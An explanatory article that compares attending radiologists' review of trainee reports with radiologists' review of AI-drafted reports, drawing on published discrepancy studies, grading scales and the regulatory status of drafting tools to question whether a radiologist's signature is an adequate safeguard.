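# Attending review of trainee radiology reports as a precedent for overseeing AI drafts

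## How trainee drafts and AI drafts reach a signed report

A radiology report is a doctor's written interpretation of a medical image, such as an X-ray or CT scan, that other doctors use to treat patients. In teaching hospitals, a trainee (a qualified doctor training in radiology, called a resident in the US and a registrar in the UK) often writes the first version, called the preliminary report. An attending (a senior radiologist, called a consultant in the UK) then looks at the images, changes the text where necessary and signs it. The signed version is the final report, and the attending is responsible for it.

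Some hospitals now use software that generates report text from the images. A radiologist then edits and signs this AI draft. People who build or use these systems often compare this with the supervision of trainees. Attendings have checked the work of less experienced doctors for generations, so perhaps they can check the work of a machine. How far the comparison holds depends partly on who sees a draft, when they see it, and what they do with it before anyone has reviewed it.

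### One CT scan overnight

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department at two in the morning with abdominal pain, and the emergency doctor orders a CT scan. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes what would happen next at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, where the researchers work. No attending is on duty in the emergency radiology section at that hour, so a senior trainee reads the scan and gives the emergency doctor a preliminary report, with a specialist attending available as backup.

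The emergency doctor then has to decide whether to call a surgeon, admit the patient or send the patient home. The doctor normally relies on the trainee's reading because it is the only one available. For example, if the trainee saw nothing urgent, the patient may go home.

Later that day an attending reads the same images, with the trainee's report already written. This second reading is called the overread. If the attending agrees with the report, they sign it and it becomes final. If not, the recorded difference between the preliminary report and the reviewer's reading is called a discrepancy. A discrepancy does not show who was right, although hospitals generally proceed as if the attending was. Researchers call a discrepancy major when they judge that it could change the patient's care, but their criteria differ.

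When a correction at Asan involves a critical finding, the attending phones a doctor assigned to handle discrepancies, then enters the case in a reporting system that automatically texts the on-call physicians. For a minor finding, the attending only enters the case. Either way, someone phones the patient to ask them to return to the emergency department or to explain why they need a clinic visit. Asan recalled 0.4% of emergency patients over eight years. In more than half of these recalls, the final report came over nine hours after the preliminary one.

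*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) mentions an emergency patient in Chicago whose preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The hospital discharged the patient, and staff called the patient back six hours later, after an attending's overread. A tally of errors would count this as a success for attending review because the attending caught the mistake before signing, but the patient had spent those hours outside the hospital with a dangerous condition.

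Trainees have worked independently overnight since the first American residency programmes in the 1930s, according to vRad, a company that reads scans remotely for hospitals. vRad describes the practice as "generally accepted as being extremely safe for patients". Many emergency departments have since moved towards having an attending in the building around the clock. Son and colleagues say this arrangement has not spread everywhere because of its cost and because both trainees and attendings have been reluctant.

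### Review before release

During the day, the trainee usually looks at the scan and drafts a report, then goes through the images with the attending, often at the same workstation. The attending can ask why the trainee called a shadow harmless, or whether the trainee checked the edge of the image. The report goes out after this conversation, so an error the attending catches never reaches the emergency doctor, and nobody has to phone a patient about it.

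Some hospitals' reporting rules require the same order. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a Chinese workflow in which junior doctors draft every report, and senior doctors verify and sign it before the hospital's information system releases it to clinicians and patients.

The terms "night" and "day" do not cleanly separate delayed review from review before release. At Asan, 39% of the recalled patients had their scans read while attendings were on duty in the building, so an attending's presence evidently did not guarantee that the attending had reviewed the scan before the patient left.

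In a daytime discussion, the attending can hear how sure the trainee is and can teach. During a morning overread, the attending mostly has a written report and a queue of other scans, and the trainee may have gone home to sleep. Overnight work is easier to study, though, because the preliminary report has already gone out and the hospital has a record of it to compare with the final one.

### The path of an AI draft

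The best-documented example of AI drafting in live care comes from Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network around Chicago that built its own system for plain X-rays. Huang and colleagues, who developed and tested the system, describe how it works. When a scan finishes, a server collects the images, the stated reason for the examination, an earlier scan for comparison if one exists, and the assigned radiologist's name. The model generates a draft in about three seconds, and the draft appears in a template in the dictation software radiologists already use. A radiologist who selects the template checks the text against the images, edits it and signs the final report, which treating doctors then use.

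So a radiologist normally reviews the AI draft before any treating doctor sees it. This makes it similar to the daytime trainee report and avoids the main hazard of the overnight one. If software had drafted the report on the two o'clock patient, the emergency doctor would have had no report to act on until a radiologist signed it.

In another respect, reviewing an AI draft is more like the morning overread, because the reviewer works alone with a finished text and the drafter is not there to explain it. But only one doctor has looked at the images when a radiologist signs an AI draft, compared with two when an attending overreads a scan first read by a trainee. If that radiologist misses an error in the draft, it stays in the signed report as a residual error, and the workflow provides no further reader to find it.

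Other arrangements keep more people involved. At the Chinese hospitals, the drafting system runs on a separate computer, and radiologists copy its text into the reporting software and edit it there. Where a junior doctor edits the draft and a senior doctor signs the report, the AI draft adds a step to the existing process without removing anyone from it.

The closest match to the overnight CT example is Mosaic Drafting, an application from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the United States. The application drafts preliminary results for X-rays and head CTs, which physicians review and confirm, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging*. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Louis Blankemeier, who runs the group's AI unit, Cognita, says the radiologist's job changes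 from dictating a report to "just QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements".

The rule that no treating doctor sees an unreviewed draft depends on how hospitals set up their systems, and they could change it. In June 2026 Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, was planning to try an AI drafting tool in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Its chief clinical innovation officer, the radiologist Barry Stein, talked to Palmer about putting the tool "in the hands of clinicians" who are already comfortable looking at X-rays. That could mean emergency doctors would read the drafts themselves, although the remark does not make this clear. If so, the AI draft would serve the same role as the overnight preliminary report and carry the same hazard.

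### Where the products stood in late 2026

Northwestern has used AI drafts in ordinary hospital work since November 2023, at first with a limited group of radiologists. The system, now called ARIES, drafts CT reports as well as X-ray reports, according to Hospitals Magazine's *Advancing Patient Care Through AI*.

Companies need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an AI drafting tool in the United States. Palmer reported that no drafting tool had it as of June 2026. Several were being used in research studies that hospital ethics boards had approved. Three of the developers hold the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, which gives them more regular contact with the agency, some flexibility in trial design and priority in review, but does not permit them to market the product.

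- Cognita received the designation for its chest X-ray model in March 2026. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, its parent company, labels the model an investigational device.
- Aidoc announced one in June for First Read, specifically for detecting and describing four life-threatening findings. On 4 December Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) still called the product investigational, while relaying favourable company results.
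- Harrison.ai announced its own at the end of November. The company's statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), describes the software as neither cleared nor approved, and adds that only 16% of devices with the designation have ever gone on to marketing authorization.

South Korea has moved faster. By April 2026, its regulator had approved AIRead-CXR, a chest X-ray drafting product from Soombit.ai, according to The Biotech Review's *Beyond the Headline*. Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval from the Ministry of Food and Drug*, reported the approval of another, M4CXR, in June.

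In the United States, there is still dispute over which AI models the rules cover. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation* reports that Mosaic has asked the FDA to clarify when a model that interprets medical images counts as a medical device in its own right. Mosaic argues that developers who market such models for diagnosis should still face review even if a hospital fine-tunes the model afterwards. Mosaic has a commercial interest in the answer because its own product is going through FDA review.

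### The argument from precedent

Every one of these American developers stresses that a radiologist reviews the draft before it counts. The case for regarding that review as enough draws on the trainee precedent, and it needs three premises:

1. Attending review catches most of the trainee errors that matter to patients.
2. Radiologists will review AI drafts in much the same way as they review trainee reports.
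3. AI drafts contain errors of a kind that this review can catch.

If all three hold, the argument runs, a radiologist's signature is an adequate safeguard for an AI draft.

Huang and colleagues, several of whom work in Northwestern's radiology department, twice compare reviewing an AI draft to reviewing a trainee's report. They write that a good enough AI draft can be a starting point, "much as an attending radiologist verifies and edits a trainee report", and later credit their system with mirroring that established practice. Both passages are about saving time and fitting into existing routines. Their evidence for safety is a blinded peer review of signed reports, which found no difference in accuracy with and without the drafts. That comparison left out any report that a trainee had helped to write, so their data cannot show whether radiologists treat the two sorts of draft alike.

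*Treat AI like a resident*, a post from the imaging equipment maker GE HealthCare, reports an unnamed radiologist's view that her colleagues need to be able to trust AI the way they trust a resident. It adds that the attending "still owns the report" and that the same line of responsibility should hold once AI enters the workflow. This makes the attending responsible for mistakes in the report, but it doesn't establish how many of them the attending will find.

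The usual evidence that attendings catch the errors that matter is the long safety record of overnight trainee work. But vRad attributes that record to "a very low rate of significant resident errors", which is mostly a fact about trainees. Testing the claim requires the attendings' catch rate, which is the share of a draft's errors that they correct before signing. A low discrepancy rate could mean that trainees make few errors, but it could equally mean that attendings overlook the same errors, such as a faint fracture, so no discrepancy is recorded.

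A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Leave aside any new errors that the reviewer introduces, and the share of signed reports with a residual error is roughly

residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in 1,000 trainee reports contain a serious error and attendings catch 80% of them, leaving 4 errors in signed reports. If 60 in 1,000 AI drafts contain such an error and radiologists catch the same 80%, 12 remain. If AI drafts are as accurate as the trainees' but radiologists catch only half the errors, 10 remain. The first AI case satisfies all three premises and still leaves three times as many errors in signed reports as the trainee case. The argument therefore also depends on AI drafts not being much worse than trainee drafts before review, an assumption people rarely state. A much better drafter could also make up for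 a weaker reviewer, but review would then contribute less to the accuracy of signed reports than the argument implies.

A weaker claim, easily confused with this one, is that the supervision of trainees predicts how radiologists will behave with AI drafts, whether or not that behaviour is safe. GE HealthCare's post fairly describes attendings as scrutinizing residents' reports to varying degrees, depending on the attending, the case and the judgement the resident has shown over time. If radiologists treat AI drafts the same way, they will check closely at first and relax as the drafts keep turning out right.

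That prediction could be correct and the outcome still bad. Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that she worries about automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice without enough independent checking, and about radiologists "just accepting some mediocre AI generated report". An attending who skims a trusted resident's work would be a precedent for that. The prediction could also be wrong without causing harm, if radiologists distrust software and check its drafts more carefully than a colleague's. Evidence that attendings often miss trainee errors would therefore damage the safety argument without refuting the behavioural prediction, though it would make that prediction much less reassuring.

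## How often attendings change trainee reports

Departments cannot read the catch rate off their own records, but many have counted how often the attending's reading differed from the trainee's and published the result. This discrepancy rate relates to the catch rate roughly as follows:

discrepancy rate = draft error rate × catch rate + rate of changes to readings that were not wrong.

If we leave out the last term, a discrepancy rate of 1% could equally mean that trainees make 12.5 errors per 1,000 reports and attendings catch 80% of them, or that trainees make 20 errors per 1,000 and attendings catch half.

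### Discrepancies, errors and differences of opinion

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020) covers how British departments should discuss such cases. It defines a discrepancy as any case in which a later review of the images, or later information about the patient, leads to an opinion different from the one in the original report. The discrepancy is also an error if the first reader overlooked something that most radiologists should have seen. A finding that stands out only with hindsight, for example after a biopsy has shown cancer, does not count as an error.

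Adrian Brady, a radiologist in Cork, points out in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) that the word "error" implies nobody could dispute the correct answer, when many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion between conscientious doctors.

Real cases include both errors and differences of opinion. *Etiology and disposition associated with radiology discrepancies on emergency department patients* (Gergenti and Olympia, 2019) describes 17 patients whom Penn State's Hershey Medical Center told to come back urgently after an overread. A trainee had read a 38-year-old man's hip X-ray as normal, but the attending saw a pelvic fracture, which looks like a plain error by the trainee. In another case, the trainee thought a 72-year-old woman's CT scan showed an infected or inflamed colon, while the attending suspected that the colon wasn't getting enough blood. Both doctors had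 seen the diseased bowel and neither was certain of the cause, so this is closer to a difference of opinion, though which of them was right mattered a good deal to the patient.

An attending may also reword a sentence without disagreeing about the images, for instance by shortening a description of normal lungs, and such an edit is not a discrepancy. Discrepancy rates are therefore a poor measure of how much of a trainee's text attendings keep. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026) mention in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* that attendings' changes at their hospital in Nottingham ranged from minor rewording to extra findings, but they don't count the rewording separately.

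### Major, minor and the RADPEER scale

Most research teams sort discrepancies into major and minor. At Penn State, a trainee read a 13-year-old girl's MRI as normal, but the attending saw a perforated appendix, and the girl needed surgery. That discrepancy would be major under any of the usual definitions. A typical minor discrepancy is a trainee's failure to mention uterine fibroids, which are benign growths. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) includes this among its examples from a hospital in Pondicherry, India.

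The boundary between such cases differs from study to study. Dean and colleagues use three grades. "Minor" findings would not alter urgent treatment, "significant" ones could alter it but are unlikely to cause lasting harm, and "major" ones are missed critical findings that would change treatment and might affect the patient's long-term outcome. Most other teams would call both the significant and major groups major.

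RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scoring system, offers a common scale. The college built it for qualified radiologists to check one another's work, but some training programmes have also used it for trainees. A radiologist who looks back at an earlier scan while reading a new one can submit a score for the earlier report, according to the college's *RADPEER* page. The definitions below follow the college's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, and the examples for scores 2a to 3b come from its *RADPEER User Instructions*.

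| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees | Both read the scan as normal |
| 2a | An understandable miss, unlikely to matter clinically | A 7 mm lymph node on an abdominal CT |
| 2b | An understandable miss, likely to matter | A subtle 1.5 cm mass in the tail of the pancreas |
| 3a | A finding radiologists should get right most of the time, unlikely to matter | A 2 cm bone cyst on a knee MRI |
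| 3b | A finding radiologists should get right most of the time, likely to matter | A small subdural haematoma (bleeding over the surface of the brain) on a head CT |

In a score such as 2b, the number rates how excusable the miss was and the letter shows whether it mattered, so few radiologists would blame the trainee for some major discrepancies. In Pondicherry, 75 of 1,250 CT scans had a major discrepancy. Reviewers scored 41 of those as 3b and the other 34 as 2b, which means that a competent reader could understandably have missed the finding.

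Radiologists do not apply the scale consistently. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 raters scored the same cases with a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Collapsing the scale to two grades raised kappa only to 0.20, and in 20 cases the raters disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all. The share of cases a department assigns to each grade must therefore depend partly on who does the scoring.

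The UK's Royal College of Radiologists advises against grading errors at departmental learning meetings for a different reason: grades can feed a culture of blame. Its *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps this advice. According to Dean and colleagues, the UK also has no national standard for an acceptable discrepancy rate.

### The published rates

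The biggest counts come from American training programmes. *Radiology Resident Interpretations of On-call Imaging Studies* (Cooper, Goodhartz and colleagues, 2008) used a database in which attendings had graded every on-call trainee reading for seven years. *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment* (Weinberg, Richter and colleagues, 2015) used scores attendings gave 93 trainees over about four years. *On-Call Radiology Resident Discrepancies* (Mellnick, Raptis and colleagues, 2016) covered two years of after-hours work at Washington University in St. Louis.

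*Preliminary radiology resident interpretations versus final attending radiologist interpretations* (Ruchman, Jaeger and colleagues, 2007) studied a community hospital in New Jersey. In *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013), a Toronto study, emergency doctors did the recording instead of radiologists, which is unusual.

| Study | Setting | Examinations | What the researchers counted | Rate |
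|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Two Toronto emergency departments, six months of 2011 | 18,185 | Misreadings that emergency doctors logged as clinically significant | 0.15% |
| Gergenti and Olympia | Penn State emergency department, off hours, 2013–14 | 81,201 | Differences affecting patients who had already gone home | 0.21% |
| Cooper and colleagues | American training programme, on call, 2000–07 | 141,381 | Attending's grade from 0 to 3, with 2 and 3 as major | 1.0% major, 3.3% minor |
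| Mellnick and colleagues | St. Louis, after hours, 2013–14 | 153,420 | Discrepancies on the department's records | 1.4% in all |
| Weinberg and colleagues | American training programme, on call, 2009–13 | 135,902 scored | Attending's score on a modified RADPEER scale | 1.7% major |
| Ruchman and colleagues | New Jersey community hospital, after hours, 2002–05 | 11,908 | Differences that someone had to tell the ordering doctor about | 2.6% major |
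| Vijayakumar and colleagues | Pondicherry hospital, on call, 2023–24 | 1,250 (CT only) | Differences that uninvolved senior radiologists found between the two reports | 14% in all, 6% major |
| Dean and colleagues | Nottingham hospital, overnight, three weeks of 2022 | 993 (CT and MRI) | Any difference the attending identified | 14.5% in all, 5.6% able to alter management |

### Why the rates run from 0.2% to 15%

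Much of the spread comes from what each team counted, so the 70-fold difference between Nottingham's rate and Penn State's doesn't mean that Nottingham's trainees are 70 times worse. Nottingham's rate is 14.5% for all discrepancies, 5.6% for those that could have altered management, and 1.8% for the most serious. The New Jersey figure of 2.6% covers only major discrepancies. Cooper and colleagues list a further 21.4% of minor ones from the same study. Including those raises the New Jersey rate to 24%, well above Nottingham's 14.5%.

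The Penn State figure is low largely because the researchers took their cases from a list of patients whom the emergency department needed to contact after sending them home. If the attending changed the report of a patient who was still in the hospital, the case was left out, though the scan still counted among the 81,201. In St. Louis, only 23.2% of discrepancies concerned patients who had already left. If the same share held at Penn State, its 174 cases would imply a total of about 750, or 0.9% of examinations, close to the major rate that Cooper and colleagues found. Gergenti and Olympia suggest that the figure is also low because first-year trainees at their hospital do not read scans at night. This probably explains little, since first-years in the Cooper series had the same 1.0% major rate as the whole programme.

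The number of discrepancies counted also depends on who records them. In Toronto, 40 emergency doctors received regular reminders to enter cases in a study binder, and they logged 28 in six months. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that busy doctors probably left some out, and they did not check the binder against the radiology department's records. In Nottingham, researchers compared the two reports for every consecutive overnight CT and MRI scan that met their criteria, so the count did not depend on doctors remembering to log cases.

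Weinberg's major discrepancy rate of 1.7% is hard to interpret because attendings scored only about a third of the 416,413 examinations that trainees in that programme reported. If attendings were more likely to score a report when they had found something wrong with it, 1.7% is too high. The true rate would be about 0.6% in the extreme case where none of the unscored reports had a major discrepancy. If attendings skipped scoring when they were busiest, that could have biased the figure in either direction.

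The remaining cause is the mix of scans. About two thirds of the examinations in the Cooper series were plain X-rays, on which attendings recorded a discrepancy of any grade 2.6% of the time. The rate was 6.3% for CT of the head and related areas and 9.8% for CT of the body. Excluding X-rays would raise the overall rate from 4.3% to about 7.6%, closer to the rate in the Nottingham series, which excluded them. But Nottingham's rates for similar scans were still about twice as high, at 11.7% and 21.6%.

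The gap between the two series almost disappears for the most serious cases. Nottingham's strictest grade applied to 1.6% of head scans and 2.2% of body scans, compared with major rates of 1.4% and 2.5% in the Cooper series. This comparison proves little by itself, because it includes only 14 Nottingham cases and the two definitions of "major" may not match. Still, it is what one would expect if attendings in both places found grave problems about equally often and the Nottingham team recorded many more of the lesser ones. Attendings also differ in how readily they change a report, and the usual benchmarks ignore this, according to *Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates*.

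The most useful figure for the argument from precedent is probably the rate of major changes in the large American series, which is roughly 1% to 3% of all examinations and somewhat higher for CT and MRI. The 0.2% rate counts only patients whom a hospital had to telephone, so it doesn't show that trainees rarely err.

### Year of training, type of scan and hours on shift

The evidence that discrepancy rates fall as trainees gain experience is weak. In the Weinberg series, the major discrepancy rate fell from 1.8% in the first year of on-call work to 1.5% in the third. In the Cooper series, the share of reports with no discrepancy rose from 95.4% among first-years to 96.1% among fourth-years, but the major rate hardly changed (1.00%, 1.14%, 1.03% and 0.98% for first- through fourth-years). Ruchman and colleagues found the highest rate among third-years, and in St. Louis the rate rose with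 seniority, from 1.31% to 1.65% to 1.88%.

Dean and colleagues found no significant link between trainees' seniority and the rate at which attendings changed their reports, but they suggest why an effect of experience might be hidden. Senior trainees may take the more complex scans, and they may commit to a diagnosis where a junior would leave it for the attending in the morning. A report of "possible appendicitis, attending to review" is difficult to contradict. Weinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing trainees within each type of scan, and found that the rate improved with experience.

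Only Vijayakumar and colleagues report a steep drop in discrepancies, from 18% of scans in the first year to 7% in the third. The size of the drop is uncertain because their yearly counts add up to 152 discrepancies, but they report a total of 175.

The type of scan makes a clearer difference. Weinberg and colleagues found major discrepancies in 3.7% of MRI scans, 2.4% of CT scans, 1.4% of X-rays and 0.6% of ultrasounds. CT has had a higher discrepancy rate than plain X-ray wherever researchers have compared the two. The evidence on ultrasound is less consistent. Counts in *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents* (Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues, 2013) imply a major discrepancy rate of about 1.7% for ultrasound, four times the rate for X-rays at the same hospital.

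That study, which was mainly about fatigue, covered 8,062 reports that trainees wrote during 12-hour shifts on consecutive nights. Attendings marked a report as a major discrepancy if they had changed it in a way that could affect the patient's care or outcome, and the director of the training programme checked each of those cases to keep the labelling consistent. There were 79 major discrepancies, or 1.0% of the reports.

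The rate of major discrepancies was about 1% for the first ten hours of the shift and about 2% for the last two. Because trainees might have been reading different scans by then, the researchers adjusted for the type of scan, whether the patient was an inpatient, how many examinations the trainee read that night and several other factors. After adjustment, the odds of a major discrepancy were still 1.94 times as high in the last two hours as earlier in the shift (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21). The number of examinations per shift made no difference. Since the last two hours came at the end of the night for every trainee, the researchers could not separate the effect of long hours from the effect of the body clock.

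Dean and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Nottingham and found none. Their test was less likely to find one because they split 144 discrepancies of all grades across 13 one-hour blocks, some with very few scans. The American result is stronger, although it is based on only about 23 major discrepancies in those final hours.

### What the changes meant for patients

*The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting* (McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) is the best account of what happens after an attending changes a report. The team read the medical records behind 1,482 discrepancies from a 17-month period to see what doctors did next. They worked in the same St. Louis department as Mellnick and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent.

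Doctors did not change the patient's management in 821 of the discrepancies, but they did in the other 661 (44.6%), or 0.62% of all the examinations that trainees had read. The most common change was a further scan (282 cases). Doctors changed a patient's medication in 102 cases, and 87 cases led to a call to the patient or another doctor. Fifty discrepancies (3.3%) led to a procedure such as surgery, or about one for every 2,000 examinations.

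A change in management is a loose measure of a discrepancy's importance. Radiology Business' *Measuring the impact of resident-attending discrepancies in on-call reporting* reports that the researchers called it "subjective with considerable variability in the literature". For example, a repeat scan may reveal nothing, in which case the trainee may have been right. However, the urgency that attendings assigned to a discrepancy at the time did correlate with how much the patient's treatment later changed, which is somewhat reassuring about grading, given how poorly the RADPEER raters agreed.

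Serious harm was rare in every study that measured it. Ruchman and colleagues checked the charts of patients with major discrepancies, of which there were roughly 310, and found no significant effect in 92.8%, some negative effect in 6.9% (about 21 patients) and a significant negative effect in 0.3% (one patient). In Pondicherry, 10 of the 75 major discrepancies delayed treatment and none led to a bad outcome. Dean and colleagues reviewed the notes two years later and found no documented harm, even among the 18 patients with the most serious discrepancies.

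These results are good evidence that a trainee's error usually does little harm if an attending corrects it within hours. They cannot show what happened to patients whose reports nobody corrected, because researchers found cases by looking for corrections. For the same reason, they do not measure how much harm attending review prevents, which would require knowing how the 50 St. Louis patients who had procedures would have fared without those procedures.

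A corrected report can fail to reach the patient. In St. Louis, 502 patients had left by the time the attending found the discrepancy. Radiologists were responsible for contacting those whose findings were not urgent, and about a quarter of these patients or their doctors could be reached only by registered letter. Eight per cent were lost to follow-up.

Outcomes were worse at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, whose figures cover only patients the hospital had discharged and then recalled. Son and colleagues traced 686 of them. Of these, 147 needed inpatient care, 40 had a delayed operation, and one went to intensive care. None died in hospital within 30 days. Patients with digestive diseases had the worst outcomes, with 11.3% having a delayed operation or another adverse outcome. The odds that a recalled patient would need inpatient care were 1.65 times as high when the final report came more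 than nine hours after the preliminary one, adjusted for type of disease and other factors. The study found no link between this reporting delay and adverse outcomes, but with only 41 such outcomes it could easily have missed a link.

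## How often attendings miss trainee errors

Discrepancy counts leave out any error that both the trainee and the attending missed. At a teaching hospital in Virginia, Jennifer Tomich and colleagues counted 653 discrepancies in 193,722 on-call examinations (about 0.3%). In AuntMinnie's *Experience matters*, Tomich said that if the attending had missed a finding too, "it wasn't covered in our study".

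### Why a discrepancy rate cannot give the catch rate

Let e be the share of trainee reports that contain an error, and c the catch rate. If attendings never change a correct reading, and the department records every change they make, the earlier formulas reduce to

discrepancy rate = e × c

residual error rate = e × (1 − c).

The department's records show only the errors that attendings catch. Suppose trainees at hospital A make 40 errors in 1,000 reports and attendings catch 60% of them. At hospital B, trainees make 80 errors in 1,000 reports and attendings catch 30%. Both hospitals record 24 discrepancies, but 16 errors remain in the final reports at A and 56 at B.

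Real departments break both assumptions. Attendings sometimes change a correct reading to a wrong one, and some changes never get into the records. If f is the share of correct reports that attendings wrongly change, and r is the share of changes that the department records, the formulas become

recorded discrepancy rate = r × [e × c + (1 − e) × f]

residual error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f.

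Hospital C has the same trainees and catch rate as Hospital A. Its attendings also introduce errors into 6 correct reports, and its department records only 80% of changes.

| Per 1,000 reports | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in trainee reports | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Correct readings wrongly changed | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Changes recorded | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 30 |
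| Errors in signed reports | 16 | 56 | 22 |

All three hospitals would publish a discrepancy rate of 2.4%. The formulas leave out cases where the attending notices an error but replaces it with a different wrong reading. The department then records a discrepancy, but the signed report still contains an error.

Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. *Factors Affecting Attending Agreement with Resident Early Readings of Computed Tomography* (Sistrom and Deitte, 2008) used the scores attendings gave to all 21,796 after-hours neuroradiology readings by trainees at one hospital over 62 months. An accompanying editorial, *What factors affect the discrepancy rate between preliminary resident interpretations*, notes that significant disagreements stayed at about three a month while the number of scans grew, and treats the study's results as support for letting trainees give the first reading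 at night. But if trainees had kept making errors at the same rate and attendings had kept catching the same share, the monthly count should have risen. Either trainees improved, or attendings with more scans to check caught or recorded a smaller share of the errors.

Some trainee reports never get an attending review. Dean and colleagues excluded 21 overnight scans in Nottingham because a senior trainee had reported them and no consultant had reviewed them afterwards. Consultant review could not have caught any errors in those reports, and no discrepancy rate would include them.

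### Attendings who rarely disagree

A department's catch rate is also an average over attendings who may behave very differently. *Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates* covers five years of on-call readings by trainees in their third year after medical school, and reports wide differences in how readily attendings issued a discrepancy. The number of reports each attending overread also varied widely, but it did not correlate significantly with how readily they issued discrepancies, so the differences are not simply due to the busiest reviewers missing more errors.

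The team then used Gibbs sampling, which builds up a distribution from repeated random draws, to simulate the discrepancy rates of trainees of average skill. They compared these rates with those of the real trainees and with the hospital's thresholds for spotting poor performance.

| Examination | Hospital's threshold | 95th percentile for the simulated trainee | Simulated average trainee, mean ± standard deviation | Real trainees, mean ± standard deviation |
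|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 1.5% | 1.38% | 0.88 ± 0.28% | 1.11 ± 0.82% |
| Bone and joint X-ray | 1.5% | 2.53% | 1.53 ± 0.56% | 1.73 ± 1.32% |
| Chest CT | 4.0% | 5.83% | 2.96 ± 1.67% | 3.01 ± 2.31% |
| Abdominal and pelvic CT | 4.0% | 3.59% | 1.97 ± 0.93% | 2.13 ± 1.26% |
| Head CT | 4.0% | 3.55% | 1.71 ± 1.00% | 1.86 ± 1.33% |

An average trainee could easily exceed the 4% threshold on chest CT. The researchers conclude that the thresholds for chest CT and for bone and joint X-rays are probably too strict, and that comparing trainees directly by discrepancy rate is unlikely to reflect their true performance.

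They also say the simulations show a large effect of attendings' habits, but that is harder to accept from these figures. Trainees read an average of 103 chest CTs each. With a true rate of 2.96%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.0296 × 0.9704 ÷ 103), or 1.67 percentage points, which is the same as the simulated spread. The same calculation reproduces the other four simulated spreads. Small numbers of scans would therefore produce these spreads even if all attendings were equally strict. The direct comparison between attendings is better evidence that their habits differ.

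That comparison doesn't show which attendings were right. Suppose two attendings each review 1,000 similar trainee reports, and the first flags 25 discrepancies while the second flags 10. If all 25 are real errors, the second attending probably missed about 15. But if the first was often replacing one reasonable opinion with another, the second may have missed very little.

### Did errors fall under round-the-clock supervision?

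The same problem affects the evidence for keeping an attending in the building all night. *Resident Performance Benefits from 24/7 Attending Coverage* (2016), a report by the Radiological Society of North America from its annual meeting, describes a study at Winthrop-University Hospital in New York State. Siavash Behbahani, then a trainee there, and the programme's chairman reviewed 29,636 emergency examinations that 17 trainees had read on call over about five months. An attending was on site throughout to answer questions.

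Attendings and trainees disagreed on 0.5% of CT scans, compared with 2.4% when trainees took call independently. Disagreement was also more common during independent call for X-rays (1.4% against 0.8%), ultrasound (0.6% against 0.1%) and MRI (3.7% against 1.1%).

The figures for independent call almost certainly come from another hospital. All four are identical to the major discrepancy rates that Weinberg and colleagues had published the year before. Attendings in that series scored only about a third of the trainees' reports. If none of the unscored reports had a major discrepancy, and attendings scored CT scans as often as other examinations, the CT rate would drop from 2.4% to about 0.8%, and most of the gap with Winthrop would disappear. The two programmes also had different trainees and patients, and their attendings may have differed on what to record.

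If the gap is real, there are at least two possible explanations. A trainee who is unsure about an appendix can ask the attending before writing the preliminary report, so the report is correct from the start. This reduces actual errors, which is presumably what the hospital wanted. But an attending who advised on a scan overnight may also be less inclined to dispute the reading later, and so may colleagues who know that someone senior has already looked at it. The discrepancy rate would then fall partly because the second check had become weaker.

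If attendings catch 80% of trainee errors, a discrepancy rate of 2.4% implies 30 errors per 1,000 reports, and a rate of 0.5% implies about 6. But the rate would also be 0.5% if errors fell only to 15 per 1,000 and attendings caught just a third of them. Signed reports would then contain 10 missed errors per 1,000, compared with 6 before the change. The second scenario is hypothetical, and a drop in errors seems more likely than a drop in the catch rate to explain most of any real difference. To confirm this, another radiologist would need to reread scans from both arrangements without knowing what anyone had reported.

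### How often qualified radiologists disagree

Such a rereading needs a baseline, because attendings also disagree with one another. *256 Shades of gray* (Bruno, 2017) describes a 2010 study by Abujudeh and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital. Leading specialists reread CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis that they or their close colleagues had already reported. The specialists disagreed with one another on more than 30% of the scans and with their own earlier readings on more than 25%.

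Bruno does not regard even this much disagreement as proof of error. Surgery or an autopsy can sometimes show who was right, but most patients have neither, and pathologists themselves disagree when they re-examine the same specimens.

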